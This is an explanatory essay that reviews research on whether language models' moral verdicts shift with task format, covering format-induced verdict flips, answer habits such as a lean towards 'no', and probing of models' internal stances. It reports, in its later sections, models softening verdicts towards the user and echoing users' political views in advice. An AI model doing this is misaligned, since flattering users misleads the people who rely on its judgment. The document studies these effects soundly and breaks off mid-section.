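# Does a language model's moral judgment depend on whether it is answering, rating, choosing or checking?

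## The tasks a model can be given with one moral case

People now bring many moral questions to large language models. Some users want advice about a quarrel. Companies use the same models to screen posts, grade the output of other models and act on a customer's behalf, and any of these jobs can depend on a judgment about what is right. Researchers can study such judgments through different task formats, asking a model for advice, a rating, a choice from a list, a decision as a participant, or an opinion of a judgment that somebody has already written. The model's verdict, meaning the moral conclusion a reader takes from its reply, can change when only the format changes.

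Researchers disagree about what these differences mean. Some think the task itself shapes the verdict. Others think the model has a stance, a position it would hold across equivalent ways of asking, and that some formats distort it. Some think models judge one way and act another, and others think many of the preferences that tests seem to reveal were never settled. Choosing between these views requires knowing exactly what changed between two questions.

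### One dilemma as five tasks

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts about everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In one post, a man is making tea when his girlfriend of three years asks him to make her an Earl Grey too. She often has severe anxiety after caffeine, so he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it. She is upset because she feels judged and thinks she could no longer come to him if she did get anxious. The man wants to know whether he was wrong to question her.

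A researcher could turn the case into any of these tasks:

- Open advice: the man tells the story, ends with his own question, and leaves the form of the reply to the model.
- A rating: "How wrong was it to question her? Give a number from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (deeply wrong)."
- A choice from labelled options: "Who is at fault? A: the man. B: the girlfriend. C: both. D: neither. Reply with the letter only."
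- A decision by the agent in the case: "You are making tea, and your girlfriend asks for an Earl Grey. Do you (A) make it or (B) ask whether she is sure?"
- A check of a written verdict: "A reader has concluded that neither of them is at fault. Is that conclusion correct, yes or no?"

As worded here, the last three tasks are forced choices, since they accept only one of a fixed set of answers. Real studies use similar wording. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) asked two models for an "immediate sense" of how wrong an act was, answered only with a number from 0 to 100.

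The five replies cannot be directly converted into one another. A rating of 4 becomes a verdict only once somebody has decided which ratings count as "wrong". The decision about making the tea is even harder to compare with the other replies. A model that would simply make the tea can consistently hold that the man did nothing blameworthy by asking, because an act can be blameless without being the best one available. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the facts and options the same in both tasks. In one scenario Dana, who works in a hospital office, can report the true emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, enter a false 29 that earns the hospital a bonus, or ask for an extension. One prompt puts the model in Dana's place, and another asks which option Dana should choose.

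Checking is also ambiguous, because a model can check what a piece of advice recommends or whether the recommendation is right, and it can get one of these right and the other wrong. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o does the first kind of check. It reads a dilemma, another model's advice and a possible action, and reports whether the advice favours the action, answering yes, no or ambiguous.

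### How a model produces its answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from all the text so far and turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) gives a short textbook account of this. The software divides every score by a setting called the temperature before computing the probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the draw more random. Suppose that "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1, and no other token is possible. The same model then answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. A philosophical paper, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), concludes that researchers could make a model look more or less consistent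 through their choice of sampling method.

A model can give different replies to the same request even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because the number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When the company removed that dependence, all 1,000 replies were identical. Such differences have much more room to appear in a page of reasoning than in a one-letter verdict.

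The obvious way to get a model's verdict is to read the answer it writes. A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can instead compare those of "A" and "B" at the point where the answer would begin. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary words. It uses unfinished sentences like "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and measures the model's judgment as the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The model may also reason in writing before it answers. Its final letter then depends on the reasoning as well as the case, because the model computes each token from the text before it.

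Reblitz-Richardson uses all of these. The model judges Dana after reasoning freely, but when it decides as Dana it gives only a letter, sampled 32 times. The two tasks therefore differ in format as well as point of view, so it is useful to have the additional reading, which measures both in the same way, from the probabilities of the option letters over eight orderings. A readout is any such combination of a question, a permitted answer and a rule for turning the reply into a verdict.

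A model can respond differently to these tasks without itself changing. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same from one question to the next, and in tests of this kind each question normally starts a new conversation. But the question is part of the text from which the model computes the probabilities of possible next words. Asking for a letter, such as A or B, makes letters more likely, while asking for advice makes common openings for advice more likely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides an example from outside ethics. As its title indicates, a model can describe how answers should be distributed but fail to produce that distribution when it gives one answer per call.

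That paper traces the failure to post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict how documents such as novels, news stories and forum arguments continue. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The model still predicts text, but mostly what this one character would say. Post-training may not affect every format equally. Dialogues in which the Assistant gives advice may not teach the model much about answering with a single letter or completing a sentence that stops after "is morally".

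### The facts, the question and the recording

Two prompts about the tea can differ in the facts of the case, in the question, or in how the researcher records the answer.

If the girlfriend had once begged him to keep her off caffeine, that new fact might justify a different verdict. Some studies change the facts on purpose. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds a clause stating the benefit of breaking a rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. A model that changes its verdict in response is taking into account something that is relevant under many moral theories.

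It is not always clear whether an edit changes the case itself. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The events at the kettle were the same, but his certainty is arguably evidence about how he treats her. They acknowledge that edits of this sort mix new evidence with rhetoric.

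A change in the question asked about a case is easier to miss. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models cases of witnessed crime and asked three questions about each: whether it is right to report it, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" On average, the models answered that reporting is right, and that they would report, in more than nine cases out of ten, but that people report in only about half. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting is right and that people do not report. Those two answers can be consistent, although the paper treats the divergence as an inconsistency. Plenty of people believe that one should report a friend's burglary and that most friends would keep quiet. Of the three possible pairs of answers, only a mismatch between what a model says is right and what it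 says it would do could count against the model, and those answers largely agreed. Even that mismatch, a judgment-action gap, would resemble weakness of will more than contradictory belief.

Vague questions blur the distinction between what is usual and what is ideal. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average number of lies a person tells in a week (8.46), the ideal number (0), and the first number that came to mind (3.5). The first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics, which they interpreted as a pull towards the ideal. But 25 of the 36 first numbers lie between 2 and 4, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. A tendency to give small numbers would explain much of the pattern without any influence from values.

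An answer habit is a preference for a word, a position, a label or a kind of reply that is independent of the case. Because of such habits, it matters how a model's answer is recorded. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a yes/no reply combines the verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and the position where that option appeared, so one answer cannot show which of them influenced the model. Huang keeps the text of every story fixed and varies only the form of the answer, using ratings from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, reversed questions, reordered options, and free-text decisions that a second model transcribes.

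Recording a model's first token as its answer can also simply misread the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the token "A" but means C. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed that, in models of the time, the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the one the model went on to write, even when the prompt told it to start with the option letter.

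### Four measures

The flip rate is the share of cases on which the verdict differs between two conditions. If a model judges 100 cases first by choosing a letter and then by giving a rating, and its verdicts differ on 12 of them, the flip rate is 12%.

Some of those flips would have happened even if the prompt had stayed the same. The noise floor is how often a model's verdict changes when a researcher repeats an identical prompt. If 5 of 100 verdicts change on a second try, the noise floor is 5%. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each case three times, and the verdicts differed on 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1, 13.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 8.3% across all four models. These rates are somewhat high for a noise floor, since three runs give more chances to differ than a single comparison does. Trivial edits to the stories flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which the researchers regard as noise, and retelling the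 stories from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Newer models can be steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models with and without reasoning, and the two-way verdict varied over three identical calls on between 0 and 7 of 100 scenarios, depending on the configuration.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two formats each return "not at fault" in 90 of 100 cases, they would agree on about 82 cases by chance. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 90%.

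People sometimes disagree about what a piece of advice concludes. For van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two annotators sorted 100 free-form replies into five verdicts and agreed on 66.1% of them (kappa 0.57). They agreed on 88.7% (kappa 0.76) when the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator. So part of any gap between free advice and a forced verdict may come from how readers interpret the advice.

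The usual measure for comparing ratings is rank correlation, which compares their order and ignores their size. Four cases rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 on one scale and 30, 45, 50 and 95 on another have a rank correlation of 1, and swapping the middle two ratings on one scale lowers it to 0.8. The correlation can therefore be high even when the ratings shift a lot. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the models' predictions of whether people report a crime had a rank correlation above 0.90 with human annotators' answers but differed from them by 23 percentage points on average.

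### A survey of 28 models in 2023

Much of this method comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues' *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They gave 28 models 687 dilemmas with one clearly better option, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. Each dilemma offered two actions and appeared in six forms, using three question templates, each with the options in both orders. Depending on the template, the model had to reply with a letter, repeat the chosen action word for word, or say yes or no when asked if it preferred one action to the other. They sampled five or ten replies per form at temperature 1, mapped each reply to an action by fixed rules, and averaged over the forms.

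A model that always picks whichever action comes first is entirely certain on every form, but its average across forms is an even split, as if it had no preference. Scherrer and colleagues therefore scored certainty within a form separately from consistency across forms. On the clear dilemmas, most models chose the commonsense action. Three of OpenAI's smallest models looked undecided there because their choices changed with the option order and the template, although they were certain each time. On the ambiguous dilemmas, most models were uncertain. A few large commercial models, including GPT-4, had clear and largely shared preferences, which the researchers suspected came from training on human preferences.

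*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reprints the exact prompts, which show a limit of the survey's design. Two templates ask "Which of the following would you do?" and the third asks what the model would prefer. None asks what is right, although the survey's title is about moral beliefs. The third template also changes the question slightly, along with the form of the answer. The models are several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest.

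*OMIT the Action* (2026) rebuilds these scenarios in mirrored pairs. In one version, a friend will put down an injured deer only if told to, and the model must say whether to tell them. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model must say whether to intervene. The two possible outcomes for the deer are the same in both versions, but doing nothing leaves it alive in the first and lets it be killed in the second. Whether this changes only the question or the case itself depends on one's ethics, since anyone who holds that killing is worse than letting die would see two different cases.

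## The view that the task shapes the verdict

One explanation for these differences is that a model reaches a verdict only in response to a particular task, so the case alone does not determine the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue for this view, writing that the moral judgments of language models are "co-produced by narrative form and task scaffolding". By scaffolding they mean the labels on offer, the order in which the model must answer, and the instructions around the story. Suppose a model agrees with people on 80% of a benchmark's cases when it picks from five labels. On this view, the 80% applies only to the model in that format, and it does not show that the model would agree with people as often when a user asks it for advice.

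Showing that verdicts often change with the format would undermine that assumption, but it would not prove that the model has no stance at all, because a model could have a stance and express it badly in some formats. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva lean towards the stronger claim that there is no stance. They suggest that the "moral judge" of structured tests is a persona that the instructions bring out, and that the same models tend towards sympathy and practical advice when nobody tells them to judge.

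### Four ways to put the same post

Their main evidence is an experiment on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which newer models have since replaced. In the standard format, the model chose one of five verdicts (the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information) and then explained its choice in a paragraph. The researchers tested three variations on this format. In the first, the model gave its explanation before its verdict. In the second, the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate block of text where a developer normally tells a model how to behave. In the third, they removed the instructions and sent only the post, in which the author usually asks whether they were in the wrong. Another language model then assigned each free-form reply one of the five verdicts.

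The researchers also had 11 rewritten versions of each post. They drew 1,200 texts from the originals and rewrites, 25 for each combination of version and verdict, excluding the "too little information" verdict. Four models responded to each text in three changed formats, giving 14,400 answers. The table covers only the 100 original posts among these texts and shows how often each model's verdict differed from its verdict in the standard format.

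| Model | Noise floor | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Post only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, changed 39% of its verdicts when the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt. The reasoning models they tested also changed some of their verdicts.

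The verdicts also tended to shift toward clearing the narrator. The models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases in the standard format, but in only 9.2% of free replies. Another 21% of the free replies contained no verdict, which almost never happened in the structured formats. Across all three changes of format, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way. Random variation should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, the numbers were close, with 20 verdicts changing to clear the narrator and 15 changing to blame them.

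The order of the verdict and the explanation also affected how the models divided the blame. They blamed exactly one party in 71.0% of cases when the verdict came first and in 67.2% when the explanation came first. With the instructions in the system prompt, they did so in 78.8% of cases.

The tea story from the previous section is an example of a fragile case. In the standard format, three models blamed nobody and one blamed the girlfriend. When the man declared himself blameless, Claude called him "paternalistic", Qwen found him "judgmental and unsupportive", and DeepSeek faulted him for trying to influence her decision. All three criticisms concern his attempt to talk her out of the tea, but that attempt was also in the original story. The researchers conclude that such explanations justify a verdict after the fact and are a poor guide to what caused it. Across all variants of the story,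 26 verdicts changed, and 24 of those changes reversed whether the man was to blame.

In the tea example, the wording of the story changed but the task did not, so it supports the claim about task formats only indirectly. It shows that a small change can alter the verdict when nobody has clearly broken a norm. Cases like this were also the most sensitive to the format. At least one of the other formats produced a different verdict 82.8% of the time when a model's standard verdict was that no one was at fault, compared with 40.5% when it blamed only the other person.

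### How much of the 55% is a changed judgment

The 55% figure for free replies combines several kinds of change. About 21 points come from replies that gave no verdict, and declining to judge is different from reaching the opposite judgment. The remaining 34 points come from replies that gave a different verdict, but many of these changes don't affect whether the narrator is at fault. For example, he is at fault under both "everyone is at fault" and "the narrator is at fault."

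In the full sample of 1,200 texts, about 16% of free replies changed the verdict but kept the narrator on the same side of the line between blamed and not blamed. About 18% moved the narrator across that line, compared with about 13% for the two structured changes. So a user who only wants to know whether the model blames them is somewhat more likely to get a different answer when the instructions are removed than when they are moved, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 55% and 23%.

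Free replies are also hard to sort into the five verdicts, even for people. The two human annotators agreed more on whether a reply blamed the narrator than on which verdict it gave. The model that sorted the replies for the experiment was less reliable than the annotators on the five verdicts. On a validation set of 59 replies, it matched one annotator 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%. It found no verdict in 40% of replies, while the annotators found none in 15% to 19%, probably because it mistook hedged advice for a refusal to judge. It agreed with the annotators much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.90. The fall in blame is therefore better supported than either the 55% or the 21%.

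Other automatic readers make the opposite error. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges classified hedging and abstention as definite verdicts. Whether free-form advice appears evasive or opinionated can therefore depend on which model reads it.

The choice of texts also inflates the changes. In the whole collection, 55.6% of verdicts blame only the other person, and those verdicts are the most stable. The sample of 1,200 contains equal numbers of all four kinds of verdict, so it overrepresents the less stable ones. Based on how often each kind changed in at least one format, the estimated overall rate of change falls from 71% for an equal mix to about 58% when verdicts blaming only the other person have the same share as in the whole collection, so most of the instability remains.

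Selection could also explain part of the drift towards clearing the narrator. The researchers sorted posts into the four groups by GPT-4.1's verdict on one run of the standard format. Some posts will have landed in the group that blames the narrator by a narrow margin, and asking about them again in any format would tend to bring back the more common verdict. But selection would affect the structured formats equally, and there the net movement towards clearing the narrator was about 7% of verdicts. In free replies it was about 14%, even though a fifth of those replies gave no verdict. The difference suggests that free advice is more lenient even after allowing for selection.

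The noise floor is a harder problem because it comes from the whole collection of posts, which is more stable than the sample used for the format experiment. A fair comparison would have repeated the standard prompt on the same 100 posts, where the noise would probably have been above 8.3%. With only 100 posts per model, sampling error matters too. Claude's 11% for the system prompt has a margin of error from about 6% to 19%, so it may be only noise, and DeepSeek's 19% is not far above its floor of 13.4%. GPT-4.1's 39% is about ten times its noise floor, so no plausible correction would reduce it to noise.

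Even that result may not be due to placement alone. The researchers describe the instructions in the system prompt as identical to the standard ones, but the prompts they print differ in wording. The standard prompt explains the no-fault verdict by adding that "nobody needs to be held accountable", and the system version leaves this out. Small differences in definitions could matter most for the verdicts that proved unstable.

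The free format changes even more at once. The standard prompt calls the model a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas, refers to the narrator in the third person, and lists the possible verdicts. The free format gives the model only the post, so the model has to infer its role, and it answers the narrator directly. The experiment shows that these changes together make blame rarer, but it doesn't separate their effects.

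### When the answer format gets in the way

Answer formats already distorted results in 2023. MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects, includes a set of questions called Moral Scenarios. Each question describes two actions, such as wearing a fake moustache to a costume party and watering a neighbour's lawn for pay, and asks which of them is clearly wrong. The model must choose one of four lettered options: "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong", "Not wrong, Wrong" or "Not wrong, Not wrong". Models of the time did badly, although most people agree about the scenarios. Given one scenario at a time, they were 37% more accurate. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 barely beat chance on the paired questions but slightly outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo on the single ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved even with both scenarios in the question when short statements replaced the lettered options,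 because it could judge each action but had trouble turning two judgments into one letter.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found a more serious version of the problem in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must kill one of two groups, which differ in age, number, sex and other respects. Takemoto had earlier given such dilemmas to language models and concluded that they had preferences, many of them similar to people's.

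Oh and Demberg repeated the test with 50,000 dilemmas on a small Llama 2 model and got the same apparent preferences as Takemoto. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

The program that generated the dilemmas had distributed the groups unevenly between the cases, so a model that always picked the same label appeared to have preferences. For instance, sparing pets was the outcome of Case 1 about three times as often as sparing humans was, so a model that kept answering "Case 1" would seem to care more about pets than about people. Once Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, two small OLMo models showed almost no preference on many of the dimensions. The largest models they tested, including GPT-4, still had fairly consistent preferences,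 though these often differed from those in the earlier study.

They then tested four open models on 16 versions of the balanced prompt, with changes such as new separators, reversed options and a request phrased as a question. Changing only the labels altered 53% of the small Llama 2 model's choices and 20% of those of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of dilemmas, and each of the other models did so in at most 1.3%. The models could follow the instructions, since they were generally accurate when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, but their answers became unreliable when the dilemma was hard.

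Swapping the two labels changed only 10% of Mistral 7B's choices, but swapping the order of the two outcomes changed 78%. Oh and Demberg interpret this as a preference for a label, but a preference for a position fits the results better, since the model mostly chose the outcome in the same position, whatever its label.

Such findings are strong evidence against relying on a single format, but weaker evidence that the task shapes the model's moral judgment. A model that always picks the second option will give a different answer when the options are swapped, but its moral judgment hasn't changed, and it may not be making one at all. Researchers need an experiment like Huang's to distinguish a model's answering habits from its moral stance.

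### Choosing a side and giving advice

Newer models offer a better test because they rarely fail to follow the format. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. Fifty of the questions were moral dilemmas adapted from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. The researchers first forced each model to choose a side, six times per question. In new conversations, they then asked it to argue for a given side, to help think through a question someone had asked the user, or to advise a user facing the decision. In the last two tasks, the user mentioned leaning towards one side.

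Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4. A positive score meant that the reply favoured the side the tested model had chosen when forced to pick one. Each question produced two scores, one for each side the user might lean towards. Half their sum measures how much the model's own choice affects its replies, and half their difference measures how much the user's preference does. For example, if the reply scores +3 when the user agrees with the model and −1 when the user disagrees, the model's own choice has an influence of 1 and the user's preference an influence of 2.

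When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength. The influence of the request averaged 3.87 out of 4, while that of the model's own choice was close to zero. When a user wanted help with a decision, the models' own choices had more influence on the replies, and this influence was more than four times as large on moral questions as on public policy. In the hypothetical version, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's choice, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it.

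The same model can also seem quite different when giving advice than when forced to choose. On policy questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B looked almost identical as advisers, and both avoided a verdict in about 88% of replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on 4%. Someone who had seen only Muse's forced choices would have expected its advice to be far more opinionated.

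So far this fits the view of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, but Pradhan and colleagues interpret their results differently. They think the model's position stays the same and that training determines how much of it shows in each kind of conversation. As part of their evidence, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the three models whose weights are public. The probes detected whether the model's forced choice agreed with the side in the prompt, and a probe trained on one task also worked on the others. Ministral followed users' political views almost perfectly in its advice, yet a probe could still identify the model's own choice with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53.

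A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers also pushed the models' activity towards the pattern for disagreement with the model's own choice. On the hypothetical questions, this reversed the replies of two of the three models, while an equally strong push in a random direction had little effect. The same push left the models' arguments for an assigned side almost unchanged. At the strongest setting, about half of Ministral's replies became garbled, but a weaker push shifted its replies in the same direction and left 96% of them usable.

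These experiments make it hard to maintain that each task produces its verdict from nothing. But they do not show that the forced choice is the model's real stance, because the researchers used that choice to define what the probe should look for. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe might partly detect something broader, such as how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character. The task still determines whether the internal signal affects the reply, and the remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call the signal or the reply the model's judgment. The reply is what matters to a user who asks for advice, and it can differ from the forced choice even if the signal stays the same.

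### Does addressing the narrator soften the verdict?

The free replies in the Reddit experiment may have been lenient because the models were talking to the person who might be at fault. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested this while still letting models reply freely. The study used 200 posts from the same forum, each with a highest-ranked comment that blamed the poster. A model answered each original post and, separately, a version that described the same events with "Person A" in the poster's place. A language model then judged whether either answer assigned less fault for the act in question, ignoring differences in warmth, hedging and directness.

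The score is 1 if the answer to the author is more lenient, 0 if the answer about Person A is more lenient, and 0.5 if the two agree. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so speaking to the author did not make them more lenient overall. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, averaged 0.56. Out of every 100 cases, its answer to the author was more lenient in 12 more cases than its answer about Person A was.

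The narrow margin of error suggests that the average of 0.5 does not hide many changes in opposite directions. Claude's score of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.50. Assuming one pair of answers per post, an interval this narrow is possible only if most pairs agreed, and a rough calculation suggests that about one in eight differed.

How often the answers differed also depends on what counts as agreement. In one post, the writer had called a friend's political opinion stupid. The answer to the writer said plainly that this was wrong, while the answer about Person A called the insult slightly wrong but defended Person A's right to disagree. In another post, a girl had tackled the writer during a game and broken the phone in the writer's pocket, and the writer wanted her to pay. The answer to the writer blamed the writer, while the answer about Person A said that Person A had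 not acted wrongly "in a moral sense" but should not expect the money. The judge counted both pairs as agreeing because each pair reached the same conclusion about the insult or the payment, even though the answer to the writer was harsher in both. Isley and colleagues present these as deliberately difficult examples, and a reader who cares about the degree of blame could count them as disagreements.

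Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, which conflicts less with the newer comparison than it seems to. Their five verdicts distinguish between blaming the narrator and blaming everyone, while the newer comparison can treat both as the same conclusion about the narrator. Their models also chose from differently named labels when the story was in the third person, so the labels may account for some of the changed verdicts. The models they tested are also more than a year older than those in the newer comparison.

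The newer models do blame people directly. In free replies to the 1,892 posts with a usable human comment, the three frontier models agreed that the author was in the wrong in about half of cases, and Llama 4 Scout in fewer than one in five. The posts were selected because commenters had blamed the author, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 9.2% in the earlier experiment. They show that an open question does not always lead to an evasive or forgiving answer.

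Instructions about tone can still change the verdict. Isley and colleagues told Claude and Gemini to keep their own judgment but be more receptive, which means acknowledging the other person's view, stressing common ground and softening claims. Both models became more lenient towards the author, with Claude's score rising from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers then had the models write an ordinary answer first and make it more receptive afterwards, keeping its conclusion. The answers became much warmer, but the scores stayed close to the original, at 0.48 and 0.50. Settling the verdict first therefore largely prevented the tone from affecting it.

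## The view that one stable judgment lies behind the answers

On this view, a model's answer in any format reflects both its moral judgment and its answer habits, so the answer can change while the judgment stays the same. Researchers can test this by measuring the habits and removing their effect. If the view is right, the remaining verdicts should agree across formats when the question is the same.

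### The lean towards "no"

The best-known of these habits is a tendency to answer "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked several models to make or advise on decisions in realistic moral dilemmas, and compared their answers with human participants' answers. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" supported the opposite course.

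Suppose a doctor must either grant or refuse a patient's request to die. A model that tends to answer "no" gives that answer both when asked whether the doctor should grant the request and when asked whether the doctor should refuse it, so its two answers recommend opposite actions. The human participants did not show this tendency, but the models showed it again on everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

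Cheung and colleagues think the habit probably comes from post-training, based on a comparison that Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "no", but the version that had only been pretrained did not. Neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of questions also shift human moral judgments, and treats it as an open question whether these effects are larger in models. This does not contradict Cheung and colleagues, whose claim is about one particular tendency.

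People answering surveys tend instead to agree with whatever statement a question contains, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, for this bias on nine classification tasks using legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in several wordings. A model might have to choose between "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause, say whether it agreed that the clause was valid, or say whether it disagreed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, but concluded that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that answer expresses agreement or disagreement.

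Braun's English counts do not support that conclusion. Braun compared the number of "no" answers under each wording with the number of times the model rejected the statement in the neutral question. This comparison works for "Do you agree?" but not for "Do you disagree?", where "no" accepts the statement. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of these two questions, so "no" should make up half of its answers to the pair. In Braun's counts it made up 35% to 40% for four of the models and 51% for GPT-4o.

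The models rejected the statement more often under both wordings than in the neutral question. The order of the answers may partly explain this, because the neutral question always listed the accepting answer first. To find out which view a model leans towards, a researcher has to compare its answers to opposite questions by the view each answer supports.

### Separating the stance from the habit

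Huang makes this comparison for 20 moral dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma offers a choice between what Huang calls the cost-benefit course, which causes harm or breaks a rule for the sake of a greater good, and the rule course, which keeps to the rule. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, each combining a model with a reasoning setting. The models answered 1.35 million requests, each in a new conversation. The main analysis uses 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

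Huang first estimates each model's stance from ratings, without any yes/no question. The model rates how acceptable each course of action is under 24 conditions, which vary the scale, its direction and the wording. Huang converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the average for the rule course from the average for the cost-benefit course. The result, θ (theta), runs from −1 for complete support of the rule to +1 for complete support of the cost-benefit course. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.95 on a dilemma named after Robin Hood, −0.02 on one about a rope ladder and +0.60 on one about assisted suicide.

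Next come pairs of opposite questions. One prompt ends "Do you APPROVE" followed by the cost-benefit course, and the other has "OPPOSE" in place of "APPROVE". No other word differs. Let p+ be the share of answers that support the cost-benefit course when "yes" supports it, and p− the share that support the same course when "no" supports it. Then:

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

z estimates the stance, and b estimates the answer habit. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it approves of a course of action, and "no" 50% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Then p+ is 0.9 and p− is 0.5, so z = 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 and b = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Averaged over the two questions, the model supports the course 70% of the time, and z expresses this on a scale where an even split is 0. b shows how much the model's support depends on whether "yes" or "no" expresses it.

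The overall share of "yes" answers is (1 + b)/2, so a consistent model, with a b of 0, would say "yes" to half the questions. The model in the example says "yes" to 90% of the first questions and 50% of the second, or 70% overall. A model that always says "no" has a p+ of 0 and a p− of 1, so b is −1 and z is 0. A z of 0 can therefore mean either that the model is undecided or that its habit of giving one answer is so strong that its stance can't be inferred from its answers.

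### Word, position or verdict

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest b in Huang's study. When the prompt asked for "yes or no", b was −0.91, meaning about 95% of the answers were "no". But "no" was also the last option in the prompt, so the model could have favored the word or its position.

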